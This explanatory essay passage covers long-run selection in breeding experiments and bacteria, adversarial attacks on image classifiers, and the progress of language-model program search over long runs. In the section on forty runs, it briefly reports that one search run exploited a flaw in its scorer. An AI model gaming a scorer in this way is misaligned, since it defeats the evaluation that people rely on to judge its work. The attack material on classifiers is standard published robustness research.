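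A fly's apparent speed depends on where it ends up in the tunnel, and it can get further upwind without being a faster flier. Marden, Wolf and Weber tracked flies in free flight after 160 generations of selection in *Aerial performance of Drosophila melanogaster from populations selected for upwind flight ability*. The selected flies flew faster on average and on flatter paths, but their top speed was no higher than that of unselected flies. They were also more attracted to light and apparently less inclined to crouch when the wind blew, both as a result of selection.

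*Flying Speed in Drosophila melanogaster Selected for Fast Flight* (Wheeler, 2013) tested the same lines after more than 500 generations, with the guiding light removed. The selected flies reached about 171 centimetres per second, compared with 126 for flies descended from recent wild catches. Their greater body weight can probably account for this improvement of about 36%. The unselected laboratory flies reached only 81 to 119, but using them as the baseline would have exaggerated the gain, because they had lost flying ability over 20 years in small containers.

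In Virginia, researchers have selected chickens for high or low weight at eight weeks since 1957. The founding males averaged 878 grams and the females 708, according to *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*. Each generation, the breeders chose 56 to 70 parents per line from about 150 to 250 birds. *Dynamics of Small Non-coding RNA Profiles and the Intestinal Microbiome* reports that by generation 56, males averaged 1,848 grams in the high line and 130 in the low line, a 14-fold difference. The lines were still diverging after generation 40, when *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* gives averages for both sexes of 1,412 grams in the high line and 170 in the low line. The same averages work out at about 1,680 and 110 grams for generation 56. Data in *Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight in chickens* (2025) extend to 67 generations.

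The longest selection experiment in mice began in 1969 in Dummerstorf, Germany. Its selected lines have passed 140 generations, and *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse* reports that selection for fertility roughly doubled litter size. Another line has been selected for body weight since 1975. Hill (2008), in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, found that this line was still responding to selection after 100 generations, although the response had begun to slow. Japanese quail selected for weight gained almost steadily from about generation 20 to generation 97.

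### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh food, where it grows back a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. Bacteria that compete better under this routine leave more descendants, without anyone selecting them. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the populations had reached 73,500 generations when researchers froze them because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

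Frozen bacteria can be revived, so researchers can compete evolved populations directly against their ancestor. Michael Wiser and colleagues did this for samples spanning 50,000 generations, and *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* summarises the result. A power law, which has no maximum, fitted the measurements much better than a curve that levels off at a maximum, although that curve also fitted well. The power law also predicted later fitness from early data.

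Under a power law, each doubling of the number of generations multiplies fitness by roughly the same factor. Generations 25,000 to 50,000 therefore raise fitness by about the same proportion as generations 12,500 to 25,000, but take twice as many generations to do it. Selecting every round therefore doesn't guarantee steady gains, even when improvement never stops.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes two effects that together produce such a curve. A beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete until one displaces the other. These bacteria have no regular sexual recombination that could combine the mutations. The fitness figures apply only to competition. An evolved population grown alone produces fewer, larger cells than its ancestor.

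### Why responses slow down

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how much a closed population can gain from the variation it starts with. His theory uses the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. Nₑ is usually smaller than the headcount, for instance because a few males father all the offspring.

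Chance alone removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the remaining genetic variation each generation. If selection on each gene is weak, the response shrinks by the same fraction. With a first response of R₁, the total is then

R₁ · [1 + (1 − 1/(2Nₑ)) + (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))² + …] = 2Nₑ · R₁,

and half of it arrives within about 1.4Nₑ generations. For the Virginia high-weight line, *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* gives an effective size of 32. The theory then allows about 64 times the first generation's gain, half of it within 45 generations. Weber's flies had an effective size of at least 500, so their limit is at least 1,000 times the first gain.

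The high-oil maize line gained 171 grams of oil per kilogram, more than this calculation predicts. Its inbreeding coefficient had passed 0.8 by generation 70, which implies an effective size of at most about 22 and a total gain of about 44 × 2.2 = 97 grams per kilogram. The line exceeded this partly because the favourable variants were rare among the founders. When a variant's frequency rises from a quarter to a half, it contributes more variation, so the response to selection doesn't shrink at first. There were also many variants to spread. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the gap between the oil lines, none of them by more than 2%.

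New mutations also add variation, which Hill estimates at about 0.1 percentage points of heritability per generation. At that rate, mutation would balance the loss by chance at a heritability of about 4% with an effective size of 22, and about 50% with an effective size of 500. Selection uses up variation faster than chance alone, so the real levels would be lower, but even a low heritability can support a response for a long time. In one small experiment, researchers selected for high and low weight, starting with mice so inbred that they had almost no variation. After 50 generations the two lines differed by about 20% of the average weight, and all of that difference had to come from new mutations.

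Interactions between genes may also release variation as the rest of the genome changes. Dudley cites a region of the chicken genome that strongly affects growth when combined with one set of variants but has no effect with another. In maize, crosses between the high and low oil lines contained less oil than the average of their parents, which Dudley takes as evidence of such interactions. Hill accepts that they may contribute, but points out that they can't explain responses in populations that began fully inbred.

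The environment can also limit the response to selection. After the Illinois breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's gain per generation rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram. The extra nitrogen probably let genes for higher protein show their effect, so breeders could select for them.

Natural selection can stop a line's progress even when the line still has plenty of variation. Suppose a gene variant gives flies more bristles but reduces their fertility. Selecting for bristles makes the variant more common, natural selection makes it rarer, and progress ends when the two balance. Hill describes an experiment in which B. H. Yoo selected flies for bristle number for 80 generations. The line kept responding, but bristle number fell sharply when Yoo relaxed selection, because the line still carried both the variants that raised bristle number while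 lowering fitness and their alternatives.

Some plateaus remain unexplained. The high-protein maize has stopped improving, although it has ample variation and its seeds germinate well. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have barely improved since about 1950, although breeders prize fast horses and estimates put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. Hill considers a lack of variation, a physiological limit and mutations that only slow horses down, and finds none of these explanations fully convincing.

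### What selection on one trait does to the others

Broilers, which are chickens bred for meat, show how much commercial breeding can change an animal. Hill reports a trial that raised broilers from 2001 alongside an unselected strain from 1957. On the same modern feed, males weighed 2,903 grams at six weeks in the modern strain and 641 grams in the older one. By then, 3.6% of the modern birds and 2.1% of the older strain had died, averaged over two diets. At equal weight, however, mortality was lower in the modern birds.

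Fast growth causes well-known problems. A broiler's legs must carry the weight before they have fully developed. Its heart must supply a rapidly growing body, and some birds develop ascites, a build-up of fluid caused by right-sided heart failure. Broilers kept for breeding become overweight and less fertile if they eat freely, so farmers restrict their feed.

Leg problems worsened for a time, then improved after breeders started selecting against them. The breeding company Aviagen compared three broiler lines from 2005 with unselected lines it had kept since 1972. The modern birds weighed more than twice as much at six weeks, yet 75% had good leg health, compared with 68% of the unselected birds. Mortality was similar, at 4.2% and 3.9%. These are a company's figures for its own birds, but they show that growth and leg health can improve together if breeders select for both.

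Dairy cattle followed a similar course. Milk yield in American Holsteins doubled over almost 50 years, and about half of the increase was genetic. Fertility fell by roughly 1% a year. Breeders responded by giving more weight to fertility and health, which probably reduced further gains in yield.

A selection index formalises this by combining several traits in one score. For the first 162 generations of one Dummerstorf fertility line, described in *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription* (2026), breeders used

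1.6 × litter size + total litter weight in grams.

They included the weight because selecting for litter size alone could have produced smaller, less healthy pups. The Dummerstorf line selected only for body weight became obese, and *Dietary intervention improves health metrics and life expectancy* reports that changing the mice's diet lengthened their lives.

Hopkins's college wanted more protein for food and animal feed, but the trait selected in the Illinois maize, protein as a percentage of the kernel, was a poor guide to that goal. The percentage also rises when the kernel contains less starch, and the high-protein line has small seeds with little starch. Plants from another line in the experiment put more total nitrogen into their grain. Most of the high-protein line's added protein is zein, which lacks several essential amino acids. In 2015 Heller started a new line that he selects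 for the total nitrogen in each plant's kernels, which a plant can't raise just by making less starch.

Population size may also matter. Weber tested his flies against unselected ones at generations 50 and 85 and found little or no loss of competitive fitness. When he stopped selecting some of them, their apparent speed hardly fell, unlike bristle number in Yoo's flies. He attributes this to large populations, which lose fewer useful variants by chance and give selection more combinations to act on. He also takes the result as evidence against very rugged fitness landscapes. But selection for flying upwind may simply conflict less with survival and reproduction than selection for bristle number does.

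## Random noise against directed attacks on image classifiers

The breeding records cover only step-by-step selection. Nobody grew a million of Hopkins's founding plants to see how far one round of selection would get, so that result had to come from a formula. With image classifiers, researchers can run both kinds of search on the same picture, with the same limit on how much it may change.

An image classifier scores every possible label and picks the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that the classifier labels wrongly, although it labelled the original correctly. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the alteration. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses two kinds of budget. One lets each pixel value change by at most ε. The other limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of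 the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

Here, each candidate is a perturbation of the image, and random noise takes the place of the base model. A candidate's score is how much it lowers the classifier's margin, which is the correct label's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong label. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero.

### Random directions in 150,528 dimensions

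A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a perturbation δ is a vector with d entries. Suppose adding δ lowers the margin by w·δ, where w is a fixed vector of weights. If δ can have Euclidean length at most ε, the perturbation that lowers the margin most points along w and lowers it by ε·|w|.

A random direction has a much smaller effect. If its length is 1, the squares of its d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Its component along w is therefore typically about 1/√d, or 1/388 of the best possible effect. Across random directions, this component closely follows a normal distribution. The best of a million draws is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which gives about 1.3% of the best possible effect.

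An attacker can instead measure how much each of m perpendicular directions changes the margin, then add the directions together in proportion to those changes. This gives the best combination of those directions, which has about √(m/d) of the full effect.

| Search | Share of the best possible effect |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.26% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.8% |
| Best of 1,000,000 random directions | 1.3% |
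| 24 measured directions, combined | 1.3% |
| 1,000 measured directions, combined | 8% |
| 10,000 measured directions, combined | 26% |
| All 150,528 directions, combined | 100% |

Taking m measurements gains √m standard deviations, so 24 measurements do as well as a million random draws. Reaching a tenth of the best effect takes about 1,500 measurements, or around 10³³⁰ random draws. By the best-of-n inequality, a gain of √m standard deviations requires at least m/2 nats of selection pressure, so selection pressure grows at least in proportion to the number of measurements.

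On a linear classifier, the attacker could make all these measurements at once and combine the results in a second round. The advantage comes from using every result to build the next candidate, whereas best-of-n keeps only the best candidate. Real classifiers aren't linear, so the useful directions change as the image changes and the attacker has to measure again.

If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the best perturbation against a linear classifier changes every value by exactly +ε or −ε. An image with d values has 2ᵈ such sign patterns. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) point out in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* that flipping the signs one at a time, and keeping each flip that helps, finds the best pattern in d + 1 queries. This is OneMax, searched in order so that no bit is tested twice. Their own method, SignHunter, flips all the signs, then each half,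 then each quarter, and so on. It needed 12 queries on average to fool an ordinary network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An attack rarely needs the whole pattern; in their tests, the right signs for the 30% of values with the steepest slopes were enough to make networks mislabel about 70% of images.

### Do real networks behave like this?

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the √d ratio for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is only slightly curved. They also tested the more general claim that the smallest successful perturbation within m random directions is √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. Across four networks, with m between d/100 and d, the average measured length was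 between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, purely random noise had to be about 400 times as long as the smallest successful perturbation to change the label, and was plainly visible.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added random noise with a typical length of 31.4 to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified it as a miniature poodle about one time in a thousand. A directed attack produced the same wrong label with a perturbation of length 0.189, and needed a length of only 0.024 when any wrong label counted.

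### One gradient step and many

An attacker who can see inside the network can use backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, to compute the slope of the network's error with respect to every pixel value at once, rather than measuring directions one by one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used these slopes for a one-step attack that moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the error. With ε set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. Training it on images with random noise of the same size still left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training a larger network on images altered by the attack reduced the rate to 17.9%.

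The iterated version takes a small step, trims the result to fit the budget, computes the slopes again and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) compared it with the one-step attack on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The iterated attack did more damage as long as each value could change by less than 48 of its 255 levels. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that networks trained on one-step examples gained no resistance to iterated ones.

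Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore trained networks on PGD's own results. They tested one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and measured the share of images that each still labelled correctly:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (limit of 8 levels in 255) | MNIST (limit of 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
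| One gradient step | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| 7 steps | 50.0% | – |
| 20 steps | 45.8% | – |
| 40 steps | – | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | – | 91.8% |
| 100 steps, with 20 random starts | – | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the first step did three-quarters of the damage. A single gradient measures the slope in every direction, so later steps only correct for curvature. The gains also ran out quickly on these networks, and neither more steps nor more restarts would have added much. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height, with no outliers.

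Those figures are old, but the best defences still fail often. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). In *VanillaBench* (2026), hardened CIFAR-10 networks kept between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same limit of 8 levels, compared with 82% to 94% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, they kept 26% to 64%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network that kept 70.69%. Accuracy still depends on the choice of attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports one CIFAR-10 network that scored 86% on unaltered images, 60% under the weakest of six attacks and 48% under the strongest.

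### Attacks that only see scores

These attacks use gradient information, which isn't available in a search over programs. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores is a closer parallel to that search.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, a hill-climbing attack that takes about 20 lines of code. SimBA picks a random pixel value it hasn't tried and raises it slightly. It keeps the change if the correct label's probability falls, and otherwise tries lowering the value. Because the changes are at right angles to each other, they can't cancel out, and after T of them the perturbation is at most √T times as long as one step.

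On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack took a median of 944 queries to produce any wrong label, although each image has over 150,000 values. When it had to produce one particular wrong label, it took a median of 7,038 queries and always succeeded. A variant that changes broad, smooth patterns instead of single values lowered these medians to 582 and 4,854, but for about 2.5% of images it failed to produce the required label within 60,000 queries.

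Square Attack, the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, starts with random vertical stripes. In each round it recolours one randomly placed square, keeps the change if the margin falls, and gradually moves to smaller squares. With a limit of 0.05 per value and at most 10,000 queries, it gave these results on three ordinary ImageNet networks:

| Network | Attacks that failed | Median queries | Average queries |
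|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 24 | 197 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 11 | 73 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 1 | 31 |

The success rate rises steeply at first and then slowly as the number of queries grows. On ResNet-50, half of the attacks succeeded within 11 queries, but a few hard images raised the average to 73 queries.

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before any selection. Stripes and squares suit the network's filters, which respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. On ResNet-50, the median rose from 11 to 132 queries when Andriushchenko and colleagues started from unstructured noise and changed scattered pixels instead. The √d calculation assumes all directions are equally likely, so a source of proposals that favours damaging directions can do much better. A language model that writes programs also strongly favours some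 programs over others, so best-of-n may get further with it than the calculation suggests.

Both attacks depend on graded scores. If the classifier returned only its chosen label, nearly every small change to the original image would produce the same label, with no sign of whether the change had helped.

### What errors under noise reveal

Random noise rarely finds a small adversarial example, but it can show that one is nearby. For a linear classifier, Ford and colleagues give the distance from an image to the nearest error as

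distance = k · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value, and k is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds as often as the noise causes an error. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time. Then k is 2.33, and the nearest error is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it.

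Neural networks came close to this prediction. For the panda, the formula gives 0.246, and the directed attack found the poodle error at 0.189. A few thousand noisy copies would be enough to estimate the error rate of one in a thousand. As long as the boundary is nearly flat, researchers can therefore use random sampling to predict an outcome that it would practically never produce.

Part of the link between errors under noise and vulnerability to small perturbations holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If a given share of noisy images are errors, at least half of all the noisy images lie within k · σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and k depends on that share. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the original image. Mądry's MNIST network is an exception to the wider pattern, because its training improved resistance to small perturbations without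 improving accuracy under noise.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting to estimate, in stages, the probability of errors that are too rare to count directly. Some networks may have no adversarial example within the noise budget, so the method stops once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. If random noise within the budget fools the network with probability p, an attack that always succeeds needs at least ln(1/p) nats, as on any pass-or-fail task.

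Directed attacks can also find different kinds of errors from those found in ordinary use. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial task for which they knew the true boundary between classes. Errors on ordinary test images were mostly close to that boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors.

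### Masked gradients

PGD fails if the slopes don't lead towards an error, a problem known as gradient masking. Some defences cause it on purpose and others by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that make slopes wrong or undefined, and others that randomise the image or the network so that the slopes change from one query to the next. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also describes slopes that are too small or too large to use. In each case, the network may look robust only because the attack can't follow the slopes to an error.

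Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, also kept quite good accuracy against attacks limited by Euclidean distance, even at limits as large as 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that this was misleading. At a limit of 2.5, the network's accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD and 36.0% after 100 random restarts. A single run of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 2.4% with up to 10,000 queries.

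Square Attack is also an iterated search, so masking defeats searches that rely on gradients, not all iterated searches. But avoiding gradients isn't always enough. SignHunter, which doesn't use them either, left the same network with 94.9% accuracy because it tries only perturbations that change every value by the same amount. Restarts can help when the gradients are useful from some starting points. Against a defence called logit squeezing on MNIST, a single run of PGD left 70.6% accuracy, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 5.0%, and one run of Square Attack left 2.6%.

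*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a more recent defence, whose error surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Much of the spikiness came from random processing of the image. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, although a significant local optimum remained.

If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the defence may be masking its gradients. Random noise provides another check. Ford and colleagues tested several defences already known to rely on vanishing gradients, and none improved accuracy under noise. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes the usual five checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of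 Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that any attack gives only a lower bound on the true risk, so a stronger search may find errors that all the others missed.

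## How language-model program search progresses over a long run

Attacks such as SimBA and Square Attack draw every change from a simple, fixed source. In program search, a language model reads earlier candidates before it writes the next one, so its proposals can get better or worse as the run goes on. Each proposal also takes much more compute. FunSearch sampled about a million proposals, but many recent runs stop after a few hundred.

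### What the search keeps, shows and scores

Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, set out the full loop of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve divides its programs among several islands, and each island sorts its programs into a grid by features such as running time. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre program can survive if nothing similar is better. Each iteration works as follows:

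1. Choose an island and a parent program, sometimes at random and sometimes for its high score.
2. Show the model the parent, the island's best programs and a few programs from nearby cells.
3. Run the program that the model writes, and score it.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program.
5. At regular intervals, copy each island's best programs to the two neighbouring islands.

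AlphaEvolve also combines islands with a grid. According to *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026), AlphaEvolve has five islands of up to 25 programs by default, and sends about 80% of its requests to a fast model and 20% to a stronger one. The model usually returns a patch to the parent program, and occasionally a whole new program. The paper's own system, also called MadEvolve, is for improving algorithms in cosmology. It works in much the same way, but tunes the numerical settings of each new program before scoring it.

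People write the scoring code, and the search can't edit it. In a second *MadEvolve* paper (2026), which applies MadEvolve to trading systems, markers show which code may change, and the market simulation and profit accounting stay outside them. Georgiev and colleagues describe one way of using AlphaEvolve in which the evolved program is itself a search method. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time and scores the best mathematical object it finds. One model call can therefore start a great deal of searching that takes little compute and isn't included in a count of model calls.

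A progress curve also leaves out what people do between runs. Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's expert users spent many months reworking their problem statements and scores before the search produced valid solutions.

Several systems from 2026 try to do more when progress stalls. EvoX evolves the rule that selects parents along with the programs. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a supervising model reads the record of the run and can rewrite the search procedure. FlashEvolve, which *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) introduced in November, normally asks the model to improve the best program so far. If an attempt does not improve it, the next attempt is a restart. The model then sees notes, the best program's score and a line about its approach, but not its code, and the prompt asks for a substantially different algorithm. Other systems, such as TTT-Discover, retrain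 the model during the search, according to *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), so they no longer have a fixed base model.

### Early gains, plateaus and late jumps

Phung and colleagues used OpenEvolve to write programs that help a planner, software that finds an optimal sequence of actions to reach a goal. They ran it for 100 iterations in each of seven problem domains. In every domain, most of the improvement came in the first five iterations. The best program appeared at iteration 9 in a satellite-scheduling domain, but at iteration 50 or later in the other six, including one at iteration 99.

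Li and colleagues report longer runs, in which each "generation" is a single candidate. One run searched for a better way to predict the signal of hot gas from simulations of dark matter. Its score was the correlation with a full simulation, where 1 is perfect:

| Generation | Best score so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.943 |
| 60 | 0.972 |
| 120 | about 0.972 |
| 122 | 0.977 |
| 222 | 0.979 |

The jump at generation 122 came from the new idea of modeling the gas's density and temperature separately and multiplying them. MadEvolve's automatic tuning probably makes such jumps stand out, because it makes many small numerical improvements before a program is scored. But *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) also describes sudden jumps in its best scores, so they aren't unique to MadEvolve.

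The starting program can matter more than a thousand generations of search. Two other MadEvolve runs evolved programs to reconstruct the early distribution of matter in the universe. One started from a standard method that scored 0.752 and reached 0.924 after 1,144 generations. The other, shorter run started from the best existing method, which scored 0.933, and reached 0.959. The longer run ended below the shorter run's starting score and never rediscovered the better method, even though that method is well known in the field.

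*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, reports how three search systems improved over their runs. With OpenEvolve, the median run made 97% or 99% of its improvement in the first quarter of the run, depending on the model, and found a new best program about six times. AB-MCTS, the tree search that chooses between new answers and revisions, made 89% or 99% of its improvement in the first quarter. ShinkaEvolve, which rejects proposals too similar to earlier ones, kept improving for longer. With one model, its last improvement typically came 64% of the way through the run.

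A search can level off even when better programs exist. In *CVEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve had stopped improving by 500 iterations with an error of 0.20 on a scientific data-processing task, and a system called ERA had stopped by 300 with an error of 0.46. CVEvolve, which lets the model inspect the data and test ideas within each round, reached 0.11. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* shows OpenEvolve levelling off within 100 iterations on a task of speeding up low-level code. The system with a supervising model was still reducing the running time, from 1,138 to 1,121 processor cycles between iterations 100 and 200.

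Some runs end too early to show a plateau. *EvoFlux* (Bhandari, Yue and colleagues, 2026) evolved plans for using software tools and used another language model to judge them. With a small Qwen model, the average best score rose from 1.90 to 3.96 out of 10 and was still rising when the search ended, after only about 15 candidates per task. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), three versions of evolutionary search were also still improving after 64 proposals.

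### Fifteen models in the same search

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models to find out why some make better progress than others. The eight tasks were planning routes through 30 and 60 cities, writing prompts for summarising and for simplifying text, finding formulas for two oscillators, and writing packing rules for two sets of online bin-packing problems. Each run lasted 30 generations of 5 or 10 candidates. In each generation, the model saw two or three parents from the best fifth of the population, with their scores. Every model started from the same population and ran twice on each task.

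Models that scored well without search also tended to finish well, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4o had the best first-attempt average, at 53.3 on a scale normalised to 100, and finished at 77.4. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged only 42.8 on first attempts but finished highest, at 81.6. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation but finished fifth.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well several measures accounted for the final scores of 119 pairs of model and task:

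| Measure | Variance in final score explained |
|---|---|
| Average novelty of candidates | 0.1% |
| Novelty at the start | 0.2% |
| Best of 12 attempts without search | 10% |
| Share of generations with a new best | 20% |
| The last two measures together | 25% |

Novelty here is the distance from a candidate to the most similar earlier one. The frequency of new bests explains twice as much of the variation in final scores as first-attempt ability does, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because that frequency is measured in the same runs as the final scores. A run's final score is its starting score plus all its improvements, so runs with more improvements will tend to finish higher whatever the cause. The measure supports the paper's conclusion that good optimisers improve often, but it counts improvements of every size, so it doesn't show that small improvements are better than large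 ones.

A related measure is how often a new candidate beats the parents that the model saw. Models that made larger changes finished lower on average, but this effect disappeared once Zhang and colleagues accounted for this rate. Large changes therefore seem to do harm mainly because they succeed less often. This is consistent with the idea that hill climbing requires each change to preserve most of what earlier rounds gained.

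Successful searches also narrowed to similar candidates over time. On the 60-city problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Mistral model were about equally good without search. During search, Gemini's candidates gradually concentrated around similar good routes, while Mistral's kept moving between very different routes and improved little. Across all the tasks, candidates that beat the previous best became rarer as runs went on. Novel candidates made a new best more likely only when the rest of the generation was fairly concentrated.

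These are correlations, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an intervention, replacing a growing share of one model's proposals with those of a second model. The second model performed about as well without search, but its proposals improved on their parents less often. As its share grew, final scores fell steadily on the 60-city and bin-packing problems, and less consistently on the summarising task. This is better evidence than the correlations, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the swap may have changed other things too.

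All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues used newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and also found little connection between a model's general strength and how often its candidates beat their parents. Across 2,126 candidates, 27.9% of those from stronger models did so, compared with 26.3% of those from lighter models. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because MadEvolve sent more requests to models that had done well so far.

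Li and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about bold changes. They found that prompts asking only for improvements rarely got the search past local optima, and that encouraging radical ideas led to new kinds of solution sooner. They base this on practical experience, not a measured comparison. But a search of 300 candidates might well benefit from small refinements, while one of 1,000 might run out of useful ones.

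### Forty runs of 200 iterations

Papers on program search usually report one to three runs per method, which makes it hard to separate a method's progress from luck. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. All three used GPT-5 mini. They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and up to 200 iterations.

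They give the best combinations for three computing tasks: scheduling work for language-model servers, planning cheap data transfers between clouds, and scheduling database transactions.

| Task | Method | Best split of 800 proposals (runs × iterations) | Best split of 8,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model servers | EvoX | 4 × 196 | 32 × 60 |
| | OpenEvolve | 36 × 22 | 32 × 171 |
| | AdaEvolve | 7 × 115 | 40 × 136 |
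| Data transfers | EvoX | 6 × 134 | 40 × 134 |
| | OpenEvolve | 5 × 162 | 40 × 158 |
| | AdaEvolve | 7 × 114 | 40 × 83 |
| Transactions | EvoX | 4 × 198 | 40 × 158 |
| | OpenEvolve | 13 × 60 | 40 × 159 |
| | AdaEvolve | 19 × 40 | 38 × 40 |

Oved and colleagues conclude that depth saturates early, citing the splits with 40 and 60 iterations in the last column. The table only partly supports this. With 8,000 proposals, all 40 runs can go to 200 iterations, and extra runs or iterations cannot lower the best score so far. The last column therefore shows where gains stopped, which was between 134 and 171 iterations in six of the nine cases. The earliest stop, at 40, comes from a run that exploited a flaw in the scorer.

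A typical run may still be improving after the best of many runs has stopped. When EvoX had 32 runs on the model-server task, at least one usually reached the top score by chance within 60 iterations. With only 800 proposals, the best choice was four runs of almost 200 iterations each. At this smaller budget, where more runs means fewer iterations for each, six of the nine best splits used at least 114 iterations per run.

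The gap between a single run and the best of 40 shows how much the result still depends on luck after 200 iterations. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible, the best of 40 scored 15% to 19% higher than a single run. Those runs apparently ended at local optima with different scores. On the model-server task, the best of 40 EvoX runs scored 26.256 and a single run averaged 26.254, so nearly all of them stopped at about the same score. A higher score was possible, since AdaEvolve reached 26.788.

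The ranking of methods also depends on the number of runs. On the data-transfer task, EvoX was the worst of the three methods with one run and the best with 40.

### Steady gain, logarithm, power law or steps?

If each round added the same amount to the score, the best-so-far curve would be a straight line. A logarithm would add the same amount with each doubling of the rounds. Under a power law with an exponent below 1, gains also shrink but do so more slowly than under a logarithm. Three MadEvolve runs include an early score that can test these forms. The table shows the share of each run's total gain achieved by that point, and the share that each form predicts if it matches the start and end of the run:

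| Task | Generation of early score / of final best | Actual share | Straight line | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot gas | 60 / 222 | 81% | 27% | 52% | 76% |
| Early universe, standard start | 100 / 1,144 | about 40% | 9% | 30% | 66% |
| Lost radio signal | 52 / 321 | 99% | 16% | 40% | 69% |

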